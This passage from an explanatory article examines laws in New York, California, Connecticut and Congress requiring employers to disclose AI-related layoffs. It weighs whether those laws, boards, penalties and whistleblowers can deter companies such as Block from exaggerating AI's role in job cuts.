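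But a blank box doesn't prove that an employer lied, because New York changed its form but not its law, and it is unclear whether employers have to answer. The form also doesn't define automation or make clear whether AI has to be the only cause or one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

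Other states are asking for more, and some proposals go further.

| Rule or bill | What employers report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | How many jobs AI replaces, which tasks, and what kind of AI | Signed on 30 September 2026, not yet in effect |
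| New York AI Labor Information Act | Each year, AI's effect on hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; still unsigned in September |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor | Introduced in both houses of Congress, not law |

California's law is the most useful of these for judging whether a company has exaggerated AI's role in its layoffs. It applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer's notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement" and give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, as well as the tasks that AI will take over.

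Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people and tells investors that AI made the cuts possible, but AI can do the work of only 300 of them. In New York, the company could accurately tick the box, and its notice would look the same as if AI had replaced all 1,000. In California, an accurate notice would list 300 jobs. Investors, or a lawyer looking for evidence of a half-truth, could compare that number with the company's announcement.

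A list of the lost jobs by role would help most in judging Block's explanation, and the law would also produce part of that list. Some of it might stay private, because the state only has to publish a summary of the notices and quarterly totals. The law might also be hard to apply to Block, because it counts layoffs at a facility with at least 75 workers, and Block says it has a distributed work model and no formal headquarters.

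Employers still decide for themselves which jobs AI replaced, and the penalties are small. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that SB 951 leaves the existing penalties unchanged. The civil penalty for failing to give proper notice is at most $500 a day. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the enacted text sets no such date, and most California laws without one take effect on 1 January of the following year.

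The New York and federal bills would collect information even when there is no mass layoff. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes annual reports that would also cover hiring and working hours, and The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says that businesses with more than 50 employees may have to file them. These reports could reveal hiring freezes, which layoff counts miss. In early September, lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella's December survey of state rules does not include it. The federal bill has sponsors from both parties and would put the information it collects in a public report.

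### When admitting AI is expensive

Another New York bill, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would impose costs on employers for layoffs caused by AI. As National Law Review described it in May, the bill would require employers to give affected workers 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or retraining. Deliberate violations could bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and violators could lose state grants and tax breaks for five years.

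Morgan Stanley's estimate of Block's savings works out to about $240,000 a year per job. At that rate, 90 more days of pay would cost about $59,000 per job, although some employers already pay that much in severance. A company that had over-hired would incur this cost only if it falsely cited AI, so the cost would discourage false claims to investors.

The same burden would encourage companies that really had replaced people with AI to hide it. They could tell everyone the layoffs were for "efficiency", which is vague enough to be true. A rule like this would probably make AI-washing rarer but the official count of AI layoffs less reliable.

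### The board and the June vote

A company's directors can check an executive's explanation better than investors can, because they can ask for internal figures. In June 2026 the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, asked Block's shareholders to recommend a board committee on technology, including AI. In its supporting statement in Block's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the fund argued that the audit and risk committee had too much to do, and that Block had not shown whether the committee's members knew enough about technology. It cited $295 million in penalties and settlements over money-laundering controls and fraud.

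The board recommended voting against the proposal, saying that it already oversaw AI with help from the audit committee and senior managers. Dorsey holds most of Block's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so a proposal he opposed would have been difficult to pass. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), which does not give the result, reports that the fund cited the workforce reductions as part of its case at the meeting on 16 June. The fund's written statement, which it probably submitted before Block announced the reductions, does not mention them. The vote was therefore mainly about oversight of technology, and even a large vote in favour would not have meant that shareholders doubted Dorsey's explanation.

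Directors also have a financial interest in the share price. In June 2025 most of Block's outside directors were each granted 4,343 shares, worth about $275,000, that they would own outright by the next annual meeting. The rise on 27 February added about $40,000 to each grant, less than four months before the directors owned the shares outright. That is a small sum for these directors, who also have reputations to protect. But a new committee of directors paid in the same way would have the same interest in a higher price.

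### Forecasts, staff and reputation

A false explanation can hurt a company even if no court or regulator acts. The risk of missing a published forecast discourages companies from exaggerating their savings, but it does little to stop them from exaggerating AI's part in those savings.

Having to rehire people can embarrass an executive who sincerely overestimated AI. But a company that knew it had too many employees won't need them back, so rehiring is least likely after the most deliberate AI-washing.

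Employees are a better check, since they know what the tools can do. Former Block employees publicly disputed Dorsey's account within weeks. Staff who think their employer is lying about AI may also leave, and the best ones can find other jobs most easily. Some may go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC also forbids companies from using severance agreements to stop people from reporting to it. A whistleblower with planning documents, such as an estimate of surplus staff made before the AI tools arrived, could supply the proof of intent that outside investors lack.

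Public anger affects companies differently. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) recounts that Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the company, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Onwards HR sells software to employers managing layoffs, so she has a reason to stress the risks, but the blank boxes on New York's notices fit her view. Block's reputation among customers seems to have suffered little, since Cash App gained users and Square's US payments grew faster after the layoffs.

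Politicians' reactions may matter more in the long run. Giella reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican sponsor of the federal bill, said AI was "already replacing American workers", and companies that blame AI for their layoffs support his argument. An executive who exaggerates AI's role to please shareholders may help bring in rules for the whole industry. But customers and politicians usually can't tell a true AI explanation from a false one any better than investors can, so their anger discourages truthful companies from mentioning AI as much as untruthful ones.
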